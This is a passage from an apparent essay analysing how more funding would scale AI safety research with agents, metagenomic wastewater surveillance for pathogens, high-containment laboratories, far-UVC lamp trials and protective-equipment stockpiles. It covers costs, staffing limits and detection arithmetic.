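| 1,000 | 0.26 | $65,000 | $4.6 billion |

A shortage of people limits spending again once donors offer more than the amount in the last column. To use $1 billion a year, the field would have to manage with one hour of review for every 217 agent-hours. A single organization can reach its limit much sooner. If the organization with 25 researchers and $8.75 million for computing spent all of that money on agents, one hour of review for every 20 agent-hours would occupy 11 of the 25 researchers.

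Cheaper agents make the shortage of reviewers worse. At $6.50 an hour, $10 million buys 1.5 million agent-hours, which need 44 reviewers instead of 13. The field gets more research for each dollar, but the same reviewers can oversee less spending.

The ratio of agent time to human time is uncertain and must vary a great deal between projects. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. In the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. Ten failures, each with three to five benchmarks and one more held back, make 40 to 60 benchmarks, or 2,000 to 3,000 items. At two minutes per item, reading them would take roughly 70 to 100 hours. The ten main runs used at most about 2,400 agent-hours, so this check alone would take one hour of human time for every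 24 to 36 agent-hours. Later projects can reuse the benchmarks, which would improve the ratio.

The ratio could be far lower for work that is harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could therefore produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments without any intent to deceive. If a reviewer has to redo most of an argument to find the mistake, buying more agent time will add very little.

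### A grant that depends on hiring and computing

Coefficient Giving is already paying for this kind of research on a large scale, through a $160 million grant to the nonprofit Resolution. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a startup that works on alignment theory, had formed the nonprofit, then called Sequent. The grant includes $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution will buy tokens for research agents and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. It pays well above nonprofit norms, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer.

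The conditions treat hiring as something Resolution might fail at, and computing as something it might turn out to need. That is realistic, since renting chips is quicker than hiring researchers. Holding back about a third of the grant also makes sense if computing and people are complements. But a funder might hold back part of any grant this large to an organization only a few months old.

If Resolution spent the whole $52 million on agents at $22 an hour, it would get about 2.4 million agent-hours. If every 20 agent-hours needed one hour of human review, the review would take 68 person-years. Resolution is betting that theory will allow more automation than experiments do, partly because theorists have more ways to tell whether a result is correct. For example, a computer can check a formal proof, although someone still has to judge whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems. If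 easier checking reduced review to one hour per 100 agent-hours, the review would take about 14 person-years.

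## Sequencing and disease surveillance

A system that searches sewage for unknown diseases also needs people to check its results, but most of its running costs can go to supplies. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that runs such a system, received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 to get results faster and sequence more genetic material. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it ran well below that because of the cost of consumables, particularly flow cells. Money for supplies could therefore raise its output almost at once.

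Most disease surveillance relies on PCR, a test that finds only the pathogens its designers chose in advance. It could miss a virus engineered to match none of them. It would also miss a "stealth" virus that spreads widely before anyone falls ill, because nobody would know to look for it. SecureBio's detection project, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, gave the example of a faster-spreading HIV. Kaufman argues in *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* that we probably wouldn't know if such a pandemic were under way now. Metagenomic sequencing could in principle find either kind of virus.

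### From a sample to an alert

SecureBio and its partners in CASPER, a network of mostly university laboratories, sequence wastewater from cities across the United States. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes much of the process, and *Simulating detection of COVID-19 with wastewater MGS* (Rice, 2025) gives rough prices for it.

1. A machine at a treatment plant draws small amounts of wastewater over a day, which gives one sample from up to hundreds of thousands of people. A nasal swab covers one person, so a swab program needs staff to recruit volunteers in public places. Costs rise with the number of samples and, for swabs, with staff time.
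2. A courier takes the sample to a laboratory at SecureBio or the University of Missouri. The cost rises with the number of shipments.
3. Laboratory staff concentrate the viruses, extract the genetic material and convert it into fragments that the machine can read. This costs about $600 per sample, half for consumables and half for labor.
4. The sequencing machine reads each fragment from both ends, which produces a read pair. A flow cell for 10 billion read pairs costs about $12,000, and one for 25 billion about $16,000, so the cost rises with the number of reads. Each run adds about $2,300, mostly for labor.
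5. Software compares the reads with known pathogens and raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one. It also flags reads that appear to join a known virus to something else, a possible sign of engineering. The computing cost rises with the number of reads.
6. An AI system helps analyze the flagged reads, and people investigate what they mean. The staff time rises with the number of alerts.

The last step can take considerable investigation. SecureBio once found an engineered cytomegalovirus in wastewater and traced it to harmless vaccine development at one of the sites. A network that sequences more will find more such anomalies, so its reviewers will have more work unless the software gets better at filtering them out.

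Rice assumes that a sample yields no new information after about a billion read pairs. If 25 samples share the larger flow cell, each gets a billion read pairs, and steps 3 to 6 cost about $1,330 per sample. Consumables account for about 71 percent of that and laboratory labor for 29 percent. These figures leave out collection, shipping, the sequencing machine and the scientists who develop the methods, so they overstate capital's share of a whole organization's costs.

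The Nucleic Acid Observatory reported a sequencing price below $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. If flow cells became eight times cheaper again, the same sample would cost about $770, and almost half of that would be labor. Cheaper sequencing would therefore make surveillance more dependent on staff, unless laboratories also automated the preparation.

### How many reads it takes to find a virus

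The basic calculation is

expected pathogen reads = total reads × the pathogen's share of the genetic material

A virus's share of the sequencing reads depends on how many people have the virus and how much of it reaches the sample. To compare viruses, researchers use a measure called RA(1%). The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Predicting virus relative abundance in wastewater* defines it as a virus's share of the reads when 1 percent of people have the virus or have caught it that week. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated relative abundance for 11 viruses by combining wastewater data from four studies with public-health estimates of how many people had each virus.

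Human viruses make up a tiny share of the reads. For SARS-CoV-2, Rice uses a figure of 6 reads in 100 million, taken from this work. Influenza is about a quarter as abundant in wastewater as SARS-CoV-2 for the same number of infections, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory. McLaren (2026) reports in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that all human viruses together make up roughly 1 in 10,000 of the sequences from CASPER. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers rather than in people. The gut bacterium *E. coli* alone accounts for about 1 percent of the reads in *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance*.

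The table applies these shares to a week in which 1 person in 1,000 catches the virus, assuming that the share rises in proportion to infections and that sequencing costs $1,000 per billion read pairs. The last row uses McLaren's finding that human viruses were typically about 13 times as abundant in airplane wastewater as in city wastewater.

| Virus and sample | Share at 1% weekly infections | Expected reads per billion at 1 in 1,000 | Read pairs for five expected reads | Sequencing cost |
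|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2, city wastewater | 6 in 100 million | 6 | 830 million | $830 |
| Influenza, city wastewater | 1.5 in 100 million | 1.5 | 3.3 billion | $3,300 |
| SARS-CoV-2, airplane wastewater | 78 in 100 million | 78 | 64 million | $64 |

McLaren gets similar costs for SARS-CoV-2, about $1,000 in city wastewater and $75 in airplane wastewater. A laboratory that expects five reads has only a slightly better than even chance of seeing five or more. A 95 percent chance requires about nine expected reads, or more if the amount of virus varies a lot between samples. An engineered virus is harder to recognize, because only the reads that cross the edge of the altered part reveal the change. If 1 read in 50 crossed that edge, a laboratory would need 50 times as many reads to see the same number of suspicious ones.

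Laboratories can raise a virus's share of the sequenced material by adding probes that pull out the genetic material of selected viruses. In *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, sequencing with these probes was sensitive enough to track human viruses in wastewater, but untargeted sequencing was not. The probes help least with viruses outside the selected set, so they can't replace untargeted sequencing for the threats that worry SecureBio most.

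Later work used far more reads. A review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, describes a study of 78 weekly wastewater samples with about 1.1 billion reads each. The researchers found seasonal respiratory viruses and a strain of H5N1 bird flu without probes. Their counts of SARS-CoV-2 reads followed the results of a more precise test only moderately well, so sequencing at this depth seems better suited to detecting a virus than to measuring how fast it is spreading.

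### What ten times the reads would do

Sequencing ten times as many useful reads yields the same number of pathogen reads when a tenth as many people are infected. An outbreak can therefore be detected at about a tenth as many infections. If infections are growing exponentially, detection comes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times earlier.

Rice simulated a wastewater surveillance system with a budget of $10 million a year during the early COVID-19 epidemic in the United States, when infections doubled about every 3.9 days. In one version, the system detected the virus on February 22, 2020, after about 16,000 infections. When Rice made the virus ten times as abundant in the samples, which has the same effect as ten times as many useful reads, the system detected it on February 10, after about 1,900 infections. Across the versions Rice tried, this tenfold increase reduced infections at detection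 by a factor of 8.6 to 10.3.

Neither date would have given an earlier warning than ordinary medicine did. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American doctors confirmed their first case that month. Where laboratories are good and a disease quickly sends people to hospital, wastewater testing may add little to the first warning. It is more useful against a virus that causes no symptoms for months, because there might otherwise be no warning.

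Sequencing ten times as many reads would also require many more people, because a sample yields nothing new after a billion read pairs and the extra reads have to come from extra samples. At Rice's prices, a laboratory that prepares ten samples a day and uses one of the smaller flow cells spends about $7.4 million a year, including $1.8 million on laboratory labor. With 100 samples a day and four of the larger flow cells, it would spend about $49 million, including $14 million on labor.

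### Better places and faster results

When viruses make up a larger share of a sample, the same money buys more viral reads. McLaren and colleagues compared wastewater from Boston's airport with samples from a nearby treatment plant on four days in December 2023. The viral share was higher at the airport by a median of 13-fold, ranging from about 5.5-fold for sapoviruses, which cause stomach illness, to 120-fold for a group of coronaviruses. Airplane waste doesn't travel through miles of sewer pipe, so it picks up fewer bacteria. If the median held elsewhere, moving the sampling point would yield more viral reads than paying for ten times as much sequencing.

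The study covered one airport in one season. An airplane sample also contains waste from far fewer people than a sample from a large treatment plant, so it is less likely to include anyone with a rare infection, and more sequencing can't detect a virus that isn't in the sample.

This problem is worse for nasal swabs. If 1 person in 1,000 is shedding a virus, a program needs about 3,000 randomly chosen swabs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one from someone shedding it. With 300 swabs, the chance is 26 percent no matter how deeply a laboratory sequences them. Even so, the Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated with a simulator that at about $1 million a year, swabs would be roughly twice as sensitive as wastewater for an engineered virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2. The Observatory warned that it knew many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten.

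Sampling more cities helps most while an outbreak is still local. If 1,000 people in a city of one million catch the virus in a week, a billion read pairs from that city should include about six from the virus. If the same 1,000 infections were spread evenly across the United States, a billion read pairs would include about 0.02 on average, and a laboratory would need 330 times as many read pairs to find six. Nobody knows which city will be first, but a weekly sample from one more city costs only about $69,000 a year at Rice's prices, plus collection and shipping. Rice found no gain from sampling ten sites instead of five, but that simulation treated the whole country as one evenly mixed population.

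Speed matters because an epidemic keeps growing while a sample is in transit or waiting for a machine. A delay of d days multiplies the number of infections by

2^(d/D)

where D is the doubling time in days. With a doubling time of 3.9 days, infections grow twelvefold during a 14-day wait and 1.7-fold during a three-day wait. The next table shows the number of infections at the time of the alert, as a share of what it would have been without the change.

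| Change | Infections double every 3.9 days | Infections double every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the useful reads | 10% | 10% |
| Results after 3 days instead of 14 | 14% | 78% |
| Samples with 13 times the share of virus | 8% | 8% |

In a fast epidemic, saving 11 days helps about as much as sequencing seven times as many reads, but it helps very little with a virus that spreads as slowly as HIV, where more reads or better samples help far more. SecureBio worries about both kinds of virus, so it makes sense for the same grant to pay for speed and for more sequencing.

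### What SecureBio's grant buys

Within about a year, SecureBio plans to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to reach an average of 80 billion read pairs a week. It will also start collecting nasal swabs in three more cities.

The network's throughput still needs to grow a lot. By March 2026 CASPER had released data from 1,206 samples, collected over about two years. Samples typically have a billion read pairs each, so the average is about 12 billion a week, though the network grew during those years and keeps some data private. If a virus like SARS-CoV-2 had spread evenly among the people the network monitors, 12 billion read pairs should include five from the virus once 1 person in 14,000 caught it in a week. With 80 billion read pairs, five should appear once 1 person in 96,000 caught it in a week.

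At Rice's prices, preparing and sequencing 80 samples a week at a billion read pairs each costs about $5.5 million a year, roughly a third of the grant. Consumables make up $3.9 million of that and laboratory labor $1.6 million. SecureBio can order flow cells and reagents as soon as the money arrives, and the laboratory already has the capacity to use them. Few purchases in any of the three fields could turn money into output so directly, but SecureBio could spend only a few million dollars a year this way before needing more laboratory staff and probably more machines.

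In an earlier grant, Coefficient Giving gave the Nucleic Acid Observatory $3 million for one year, with a target of a combined three 25-billion-read runs a week at the observatory's own laboratory and the University of Missouri. At Rice's prices, the flow cells alone would cost $2.5 million a year, leaving little for preparing samples.

SecureBio expects to get faster results mostly through engineering and operations rather than new research. It has to transport samples faster, automate their preparation so that it can handle many in parallel, and reorganize its software to use a lot of rented computing for a short time. It can therefore recruit logistics staff and software engineers, who are easier to find than experts in detecting unknown viruses.

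Once engineers have automated a step, it stays faster long after the first year, while a flow cell is used up in one run. A laboratory that handles more samples can also fill a flow cell sooner. With 10 samples a week, it would have to wait more than two weeks to fill a 25-billion-read cell or waste most of it, but with 80 it can fill about three a week. More samples therefore make fast results cheaper, which is another reason to fund both larger sample numbers and faster results.

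The grant also pays for work that purchases can't speed up much. SecureBio will check that its method doesn't systematically miss some types of virus and hire outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade detection. Another SecureBio team tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio told the OpenAI Foundation that the money wouldn't influence those tests, and it keeps that team's budget and leadership separate from the detection work.

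### A national system for the United States

IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal system. It itemizes $80 million for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

- $44 million would pay for nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, with results in less than a day. IFP estimates that this would detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015 percent of air travelers.
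- $10 million would pay for wastewater from airplanes at six airports, which would detect a different set of pathogens before 0.04 percent of travelers were infected.
- $26 million would pay for sequencing patients' respiratory samples that had tested negative for known pathogens, through existing partnerships with commercial laboratories.

The swabs are expensive partly because detecting a rare infection requires swabbing so many people. If 0.015 percent of travelers were carrying a virus, a program would need about 20,000 swabs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one carrier. Pooling lets a laboratory sequence many swabs together, but staff still have to collect each one.

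IFP's detection estimates come from its own simulations and should be treated as targets. It wants wastewater data within 48 hours, faster than the three days SecureBio is still working toward. If infections double every 3.9 days and data meant to arrive in two days takes two weeks, there would be more than eight times as many infections by the time of the alert. SecureBio hopes to use its grant to show governments what a larger system would cost and achieve, and that evidence could be very valuable before anyone spends $100 million a year.

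In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, CDC asks Congress for an extra $45 million for Biothreat Radar, an initiative that includes metagenomic sequencing.

| | IFP proposal | CDC's requested increase |
|---|---|---|
| Travelers | $54 million | $22 million |
| Domestic samples, through CDC's sequencing program | $26 million | $23 million |
| Total | $80 million | $45 million |

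The categories match only roughly, because CDC would also spend its money on testing for more known pathogens and building general sequencing capacity in the United States. The traveler program that CDC would expand already works. In June 2025 it detected the world's first known case of a new strain of H3N2 influenza, and by January 2026 more than a million air travelers had volunteered for it.

Grimm, of SecureBio, wrote in *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* that no US government program used metagenomic sequencing at scale. Grimm suggested starting by sequencing 10 to 20 percent of the samples that CDC's wastewater and traveler programs already collect. The parts of those programs run with private companies cost $37 million a year. Adding sequencing to these existing programs would avoid much of the hiring that a new collection network would require.

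This only works if the existing programs survive. Otherwise, a donor who pays for sequencing could end up with too few samples to sequence. The government put more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief money into the national wastewater surveillance system between 2021 and 2024, but Congress had given it no dedicated regular funding by May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). CDC was keeping it going with unspent pandemic money. Public health groups asked Congress for at least $120 million to continue it, more than the whole IFP proposal.

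Private companies can also do some of the work. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes a metagenomic program that Biobot Analytics, a wastewater-testing company, ran with academic partners during the 2026 World Cup. A government that can't hire laboratory staff quickly could buy results from such a company, though the company would then have to hire the staff itself.

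### Whether anyone acts on an alert

SecureBio considers detection worthwhile only if it comes early enough for an effective response, and there are good reasons to doubt that an effective response would follow. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* quotes Prashant Yadav, an expert in medical supplies, who sees no cohesive emergency plan in the federal budget and argues that diffuse responsibility keeps the government from setting clear priorities.

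Slow decisions could cancel the whole benefit of extra sequencing. With infections doubling every 3.9 days, sequencing ten times as many reads brings an alert forward by 13 days. If officials then spend 13 days arguing over whether five strange reads are a laboratory error, they act no earlier than they would have with the old system and an immediate decision. Metagenomic data are noisy, so some doubt about early alerts would be reasonable.

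Sewage tests for measles have given health officials time to send staff and start vaccination campaigns before many patients appeared, and a senior CDC official told the Washington Examiner that this often lets them stop an outbreak early. A new virus would have no vaccine or familiar set of responses, but an alert would still give scientists part of its genome, which they need to design a PCR test. Officials could then find out how far the virus had spread and decide whether to isolate patients or hand out stored masks.

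The potential benefit is so large that even a poor response might justify the cost. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that the national wastewater system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19, or almost $500 billion for the whole country. If a poor response achieved only 1 percent of that, a system costing $120 million a year would still pay for itself by helping in one such pandemic every 40 years. There would be no benefit if officials ignored the alert altogether. RAND's figure is also only a rough guide to the value of metagenomic sequencing, because the existing system mostly tests for known pathogens.

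Funders can reduce that risk fairly cheaply. Helena, an organization that has designed its own surveillance system, recommends deciding in advance when a weak signal calls for action. A few experienced people could write these rules and rehearse them with the agencies involved. This is the same kind of work as nuclear policy, and a larger sequencing budget would not speed it up.

Responding takes many more people. One CDC program awards more than $200 million a year to state and local health departments and supports over 3,000 infectious disease staff there. For 2027, CDC requested $45 million more for Biothreat Radar but no increase in that program's own $40 million budget line, which pays for about 500 people. At the same cost per person, the $45 million would pay for about 560 more staff to investigate outbreaks.

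## Wet laboratories, protective equipment and stockpiles

An early warning gives scientists part of a new pathogen's genome, but laboratory researchers still have to find out which drugs, filters or lamps stop it. American regulators sort laboratories into four biosafety levels (BSL), from BSL-1 for microbes that pose little hazard to BSL-4 for the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola. High containment means BSL-3 and BSL-4, which need stronger decontamination equipment and rooms that can be made airtight. Much of the work on masks and lamps needs only BSL-2, because researchers can test them on milder microbes in place of dangerous ones.

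### What laboratories cost to build and run

Fitting out laboratory space in the United States costs $700 to $800 per square foot at BSL-1 and BSL-2 and $1,000 to $1,300 at BSL-3, according to Lab Design News' *Understanding Key Cost Drivers for Lab Construction Projects in 2026 and Beyond*. At those prices, 5,000 square feet would cost $3.5 million to $4 million at the lower levels and $5 million to $6.5 million at BSL-3. Equipment, design fees and security systems are extra.

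Whole buildings cost far more. A BSL-3 public health laboratory in Vermont cost $31 million and took 18 months to build, according to Building Design+Construction, and about 40 percent of the money went into the mechanical system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has broken ground on a $228 million laboratory in Denver. Lab Design News' *GSA and FDA Break Ground on $228M BSL-3 Food Safety Lab* reports that it will have 30,500 square feet of microbiology and chemistry space, so the whole building will cost about $7,500 per square foot of laboratory space.

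The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, is at the top of the range. Researchers there will study livestock diseases, including some that also infect people. It cost $1.25 billion, up from an initial estimate of $451 million, according to Fortune (2023). *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* (2020), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the running costs at about $200 million a year for a staff of 421. Only 135 would work in the science program. The other 286 would operate and maintain the building, and USDA's *NBAF Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists jobs that include security, ventilation, animal care and warehouse management.

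If these employees cost an average of $150,000 each, payroll would be $63 million, or about a third of the running costs, and the capital share would be about two-thirds, excluding construction. The whole budget comes to about $1.5 million a year for each member of the science staff, roughly twice the cost of an AI safety researcher with $40,000 a month of computing. Most of that cost remains when a scientist leaves, so a half-empty high-containment laboratory can add scientists at little extra cost, but a full one needs new space first.

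### Why high containment is slow to expand

Federal, state and city governments fully funded the construction of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, but the laboratory still isn't ready for the work it was designed to do. The dates come from the USDA Office of Inspector General's audit, *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (July 2026).

| Date | Step |
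|---|---|
| 2004 | A presidential directive orders a plan for new laboratories |
| 2009 | The Department of Homeland Security picks the site |
| 2015 | Work on the laboratory building begins |
| May 2022 | Construction ends, according to the department |
| February 2024 | The Department of Agriculture (USDA) takes over, and BSL-2 work begins |
| Spring 2027 | Expected approval for BSL-3 work with the most tightly regulated pathogens |
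| No date set | BSL-4 work |

Much of the recent delay comes from commissioning, the process of testing every system and documenting that it works. Homeland Security declared it complete in 2023, but outside reviewers found missing tests and records. USDA then hired a contractor to commission the building again. The contractor found problems with the air supply, room seals and pressure monitoring, many of them in hundreds of places. The auditors put the extra cost at $78.4 million, including $35.3 million to operate laboratory space that couldn't yet do its intended work.

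USDA has to fix the faults before work starts, because American law bars any laboratory from holding select agents (pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous) until regulators have inspected the building and registered the laboratory. In the meantime, the expansion has probably reduced this kind of research, because USDA stopped research in 2025 at the Plum Island laboratory that NBAF will replace. Diagnostic work continues there.

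Staff can be as hard to replace as the building. Some Plum Island experts didn't plan to move to Kansas, so USDA set up a graduate program to train successors. It had 16 students in 2020, according to GAO.

Converting an existing building can be quicker but is rarely simple. An architect quoted by Tradeline says that most of these projects cover 2,000 to 5,000 square feet and can cost a surprising amount per square foot. Builders have to find room for filters close to the laboratory, run new ducts through occupied floors and seal the gaps around every pipe, light and electrical outlet.

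Local opposition can keep a finished laboratory from operating at its intended biosafety level. The National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) lists four laboratories that were built for BSL-4 work but could not do it for this reason, including one in Tokyo that dated from the early 1980s.

The British government is rebuilding its main animal health laboratories at Weybridge. The first facilities should open in 2027 and the full center should be operating by 2034, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Vet Times reports that the National Audit Office had put the full cost at £2.8 billion, and that an opposition politician says the plans still fall £200 million short.

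Demand for high containment also rises and falls. Building Design+Construction's *BSL conversions* says that many American institutions closed BSL-3 space in the years before COVID-19, then found they needed it. Between 2003 and 2013, federal funding for health research had fallen by more than 20 percent after inflation. Donors therefore need to budget for upkeep as well as construction. At a workshop described in National Academies' *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (2019), one participant advised funders to think of a laboratory as an investment, not a donation.

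### Renting rooms and buying results

A small organization can avoid most of these costs by renting. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Pricing* lists a BSL-3 room of about 160 square feet for $525 a month, plus $1,050 per project, $10.50 each time a person enters and $15.75 for each load of waste or equipment sterilized. If two people enter on 250 days a year and sterilize 100 loads, the total for the year is about $14,000. The *Schedule of Charges* from Kansas State University's Biosecurity Research Institute lists a 200-square-foot BSL-3 room at $162 a day, or $59,000 a year, for the university's own researchers, including routine support. Outside users have to ask for a quote.

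Even the higher price is less than a quarter of the $250,000 a year that a researcher costs in the earlier examples. A project that would need a lot of capital to build a laboratory can therefore rent one and spend mainly on staff. But rents are this low only because a university has already paid for the building. The fit-out alone for 160 square feet would cost $160,000 to $208,000. The Kansas institute has only a few rooms of each size, and once they are full, spending more on rent can only displace another tenant.

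Researchers can also pay a contract laboratory for results. This works best for standard tests, such as measuring how many particles a filter stops or how many common microbes a lamp kills. It works poorly while a method is still changing, because researchers learn from watching the method fail. To work with a select agent, the contractor needs the same registration as any other laboratory, and its staff need clearance. The Kansas institute helps its users get these approvals.

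Automated laboratories use robots to carry out customers' instructions. The robots are good at moving small amounts of liquid between plates, which suits experiments that repeat one step under hundreds of conditions. They are much worse at judging whether cells look healthy or repairing a protocol that has gone wrong. Few operators have a commercial reason to automate BSL-4 work. For now, automation is more useful for preparing sequencing samples and screening possible antibodies than for handling dangerous live viruses or testing equipment on people.

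AI advice hasn't made experienced technicians unnecessary either. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of virology tasks in a BSL-2 laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent finished, compared with 6.6 percent of those with just the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may help more. Still, the result suggests that buying AI tokens can't replace a laboratory's experienced technicians as easily as it can replace some of an AI safety group's programmers.

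### Far-UVC lamps, from test chamber to purchase

Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet lamps kill microbes but can also damage skin and eyes. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, typically 222 nanometers, and barely penetrates living tissue, so it could disinfect the air while people are in the room. Researchers at Columbia University first tested it in small chambers, and later experiments in a room-sized chamber suggested that it could also work at a realistic scale, according to Physics World. Slides hosted by the FDA describe extensive evidence that it is safe for skin and eyes within current exposure limits.

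Laboratory studies like these are cheap. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, has awarded about $100,000 each to projects on far-UVC and airborne microbes, according to Longterm Wiki, whose summaries are machine-written and may contain errors. Studies cost much more when researchers have to show that fewer people fall ill.

The evidence on that question is still limited. A review by the American research center PreMiEr (2026) found that far-UVC can reduce contamination on hospital surfaces and in the air, but most of the studies were short and done under controlled conditions. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, studied 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes for six months. The researchers didn't assign the lamps at random, and only two homes had them, so one outbreak could have changed the result. One of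 the four authors works for a lamp maker.

An Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in care homes, not necessarily far-UVC, gives a better idea of how large a trial has to be. InSight+ (2026) reports that its main measure showed no statistically significant benefit. Over the whole study, however, there were 12.2 percent fewer infections while the lamps were on, or about 90 fewer per 1,000 residents a year. That implies about 0.74 infections per resident per year without the lamps and 0.65 with them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference, a trial needs roughly this many resident-years in each group:

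7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two infection rates. The answer is about 1,340 per group, or 2,700 in total. Infections also spread within a home, so 50 residents of one home provide less information than 50 people in different places. The total has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the number of residents per home and c is the correlation between their results. With 50 residents and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs about 5,300 resident-years. The Danish study had about 320.

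Larger and better trials are under way or planned. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* randomly assigns neighborhoods within care homes to real lamps or identical-looking fakes and compares infections over three years. PreMiEr is helping to run a similar comparison at the sinks of two Bolivian hospitals, though it measures microbes rather than illness. Blueprint Biosecurity's five-year program includes a randomized trial in about 50 settings.

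The table shows how spending could grow. Its staff numbers are guesses, and its spending figures are based on assumed costs of $1,000 per resident-year for a trial and $500 per lamp, including installation.

| Stage | Specialists | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test in a chamber | 2 to 5 microbiologists and physicists | $100,000 |
| Randomized trial with 5,300 resident-years | 10 to 20 doctors, statisticians and trial managers | $5.3 million |
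| One lamp for each of a million care-home residents | a few dozen engineers and safety experts, plus many electricians | $500 million |

The cost rises about fiftyfold at the trial stage and almost a hundredfold at purchase, while the number of specialists rises far less. But the trial takes years, and a donor who bought a million lamps before it ended could be paying for something that barely reduces illness. Outside hospitals, few building owners have much reason to order the lamps, because the owner pays for them while everyone in the building benefits from the cleaner air. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to expand and cut prices, though a large order from a government or foundation could give them one.

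### What a stockpile would cost

In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, published in early 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley argued that protective projects could absorb a lot of money and that many didn't depend on expertise in biology. They thought most of the projects on their list could each reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by more than about 1 percent of its current level, though they had not investigated the details thoroughly. One goal was to make protective suits cheap enough for the US government to buy 100 million. They were more cautious about vaccines and drugs, partly because some of that research could also help people engineer viruses.

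The yearly cost of keeping a stockpile is

people covered × (price per person / shelf life in years + yearly storage per person)

The next table covers 100 million people. Equipment on this scale has no settled price, so the prices, shelf lives and storage costs are assumed round numbers.

| Equipment for each person | Price | Shelf life | Storage per year | First purchase | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
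| One reusable respirator with spare filters | $30 | 10 years | $0.50 | $3 billion | $350 million |
| 180 disposable respirators at $1 each | $180 | 5 years | $3 | $18 billion | $3.9 billion |
| One protective suit | $300 | 10 years | $3 | $30 billion | $3.3 billion |

Even the cheapest option would cost almost twice as much in its first year as the total philanthropic funding Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026. Fifty people at $150,000 each could probably manage the contracts, warehouses and inspections for about 2 percent of the yearly cost.

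Handing out the equipment would take far more labor. Snyder-Beattie and Alley note that people need training to fit existing masks properly. Fitting 100 million people at 15 minutes each would take 25 million hours, or more than 14,000 working years. A respirator that people could fit without help would remove most of that work. Product design is therefore one of the better uses of research money in this area, since a few engineers could improve the value of a purchase worth billions.

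The value of the stockpile also depends on the yearly chance of an emergency that calls for the respirators, which nobody knows well. At $3.50 a year per person, the stockpile costs $350 for each person it eventually equips if that chance is 1 percent, and $3,500 if it is 0.1 percent. Either could be a bargain in a pandemic that would otherwise stop hospitals and power plants from working.

### Objections to large stockpiles

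Stockpiles can become obsolete, though this is a bigger problem for vaccines than for respirators. An attacker may be able to engineer a virus that escapes a vaccine, but can't easily make one that passes through a good filter. Respirators still become outdated as their rubber ages and designs improve. If a better respirator made the stock worthless after five years, the yearly cost would rise from $350 million to $650 million. Buying a tenth of the stock each year would reduce that risk and spread out the expiry dates, but it would leave most people uncovered for the first few years.

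Stockpiles can also be neglected, because few people notice them during a decade without a pandemic and their upkeep is an easy budget cut. Hospitals could use the oldest disposable masks in the stockpile and replace them with new ones, so that the stock never expires all at once. This works only for products that hospitals use in normal times, and only in the quantities they use.

Donors may not find enough protective equipment to buy. According to Longterm Wiki, a 2024 study by Blueprint Biosecurity concluded that the industry couldn't produce enough. A donor who suddenly ordered 100 million respirators could drive up the price for hospitals, much as extra salary money drives up pay when there are too few researchers. A smaller order repeated for several years would give manufacturers a reason to build new production lines.

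Many people would also say that governments should pay for stockpiles, which protect the whole population. A donation might merely replace money that a government would have spent. Governments do buy on this scale. Under one contract, the US government bought 29.4 million doses of anthrax vaccine for $911 million, or $31 a dose. But a congressional investigation found in 2021 that this one vaccine had taken up nearly half the budget of the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medical supplies, over the previous decade. That spending reflects the 2001 anthrax letter attacks more than the range of possible future attacks.

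That record gives donors a reason to pay for what governments overlook, such as design, independent testing and a first order that proves the product works. It gives them less reason to buy the whole stockpile, since $3 billion would be a very large sum for them but a small one for the US government. Snyder-Beattie and Alley also warn that rival countries might see a huge American order as preparation for biological war, so they suggest selling the equipment everywhere.

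### Refuges

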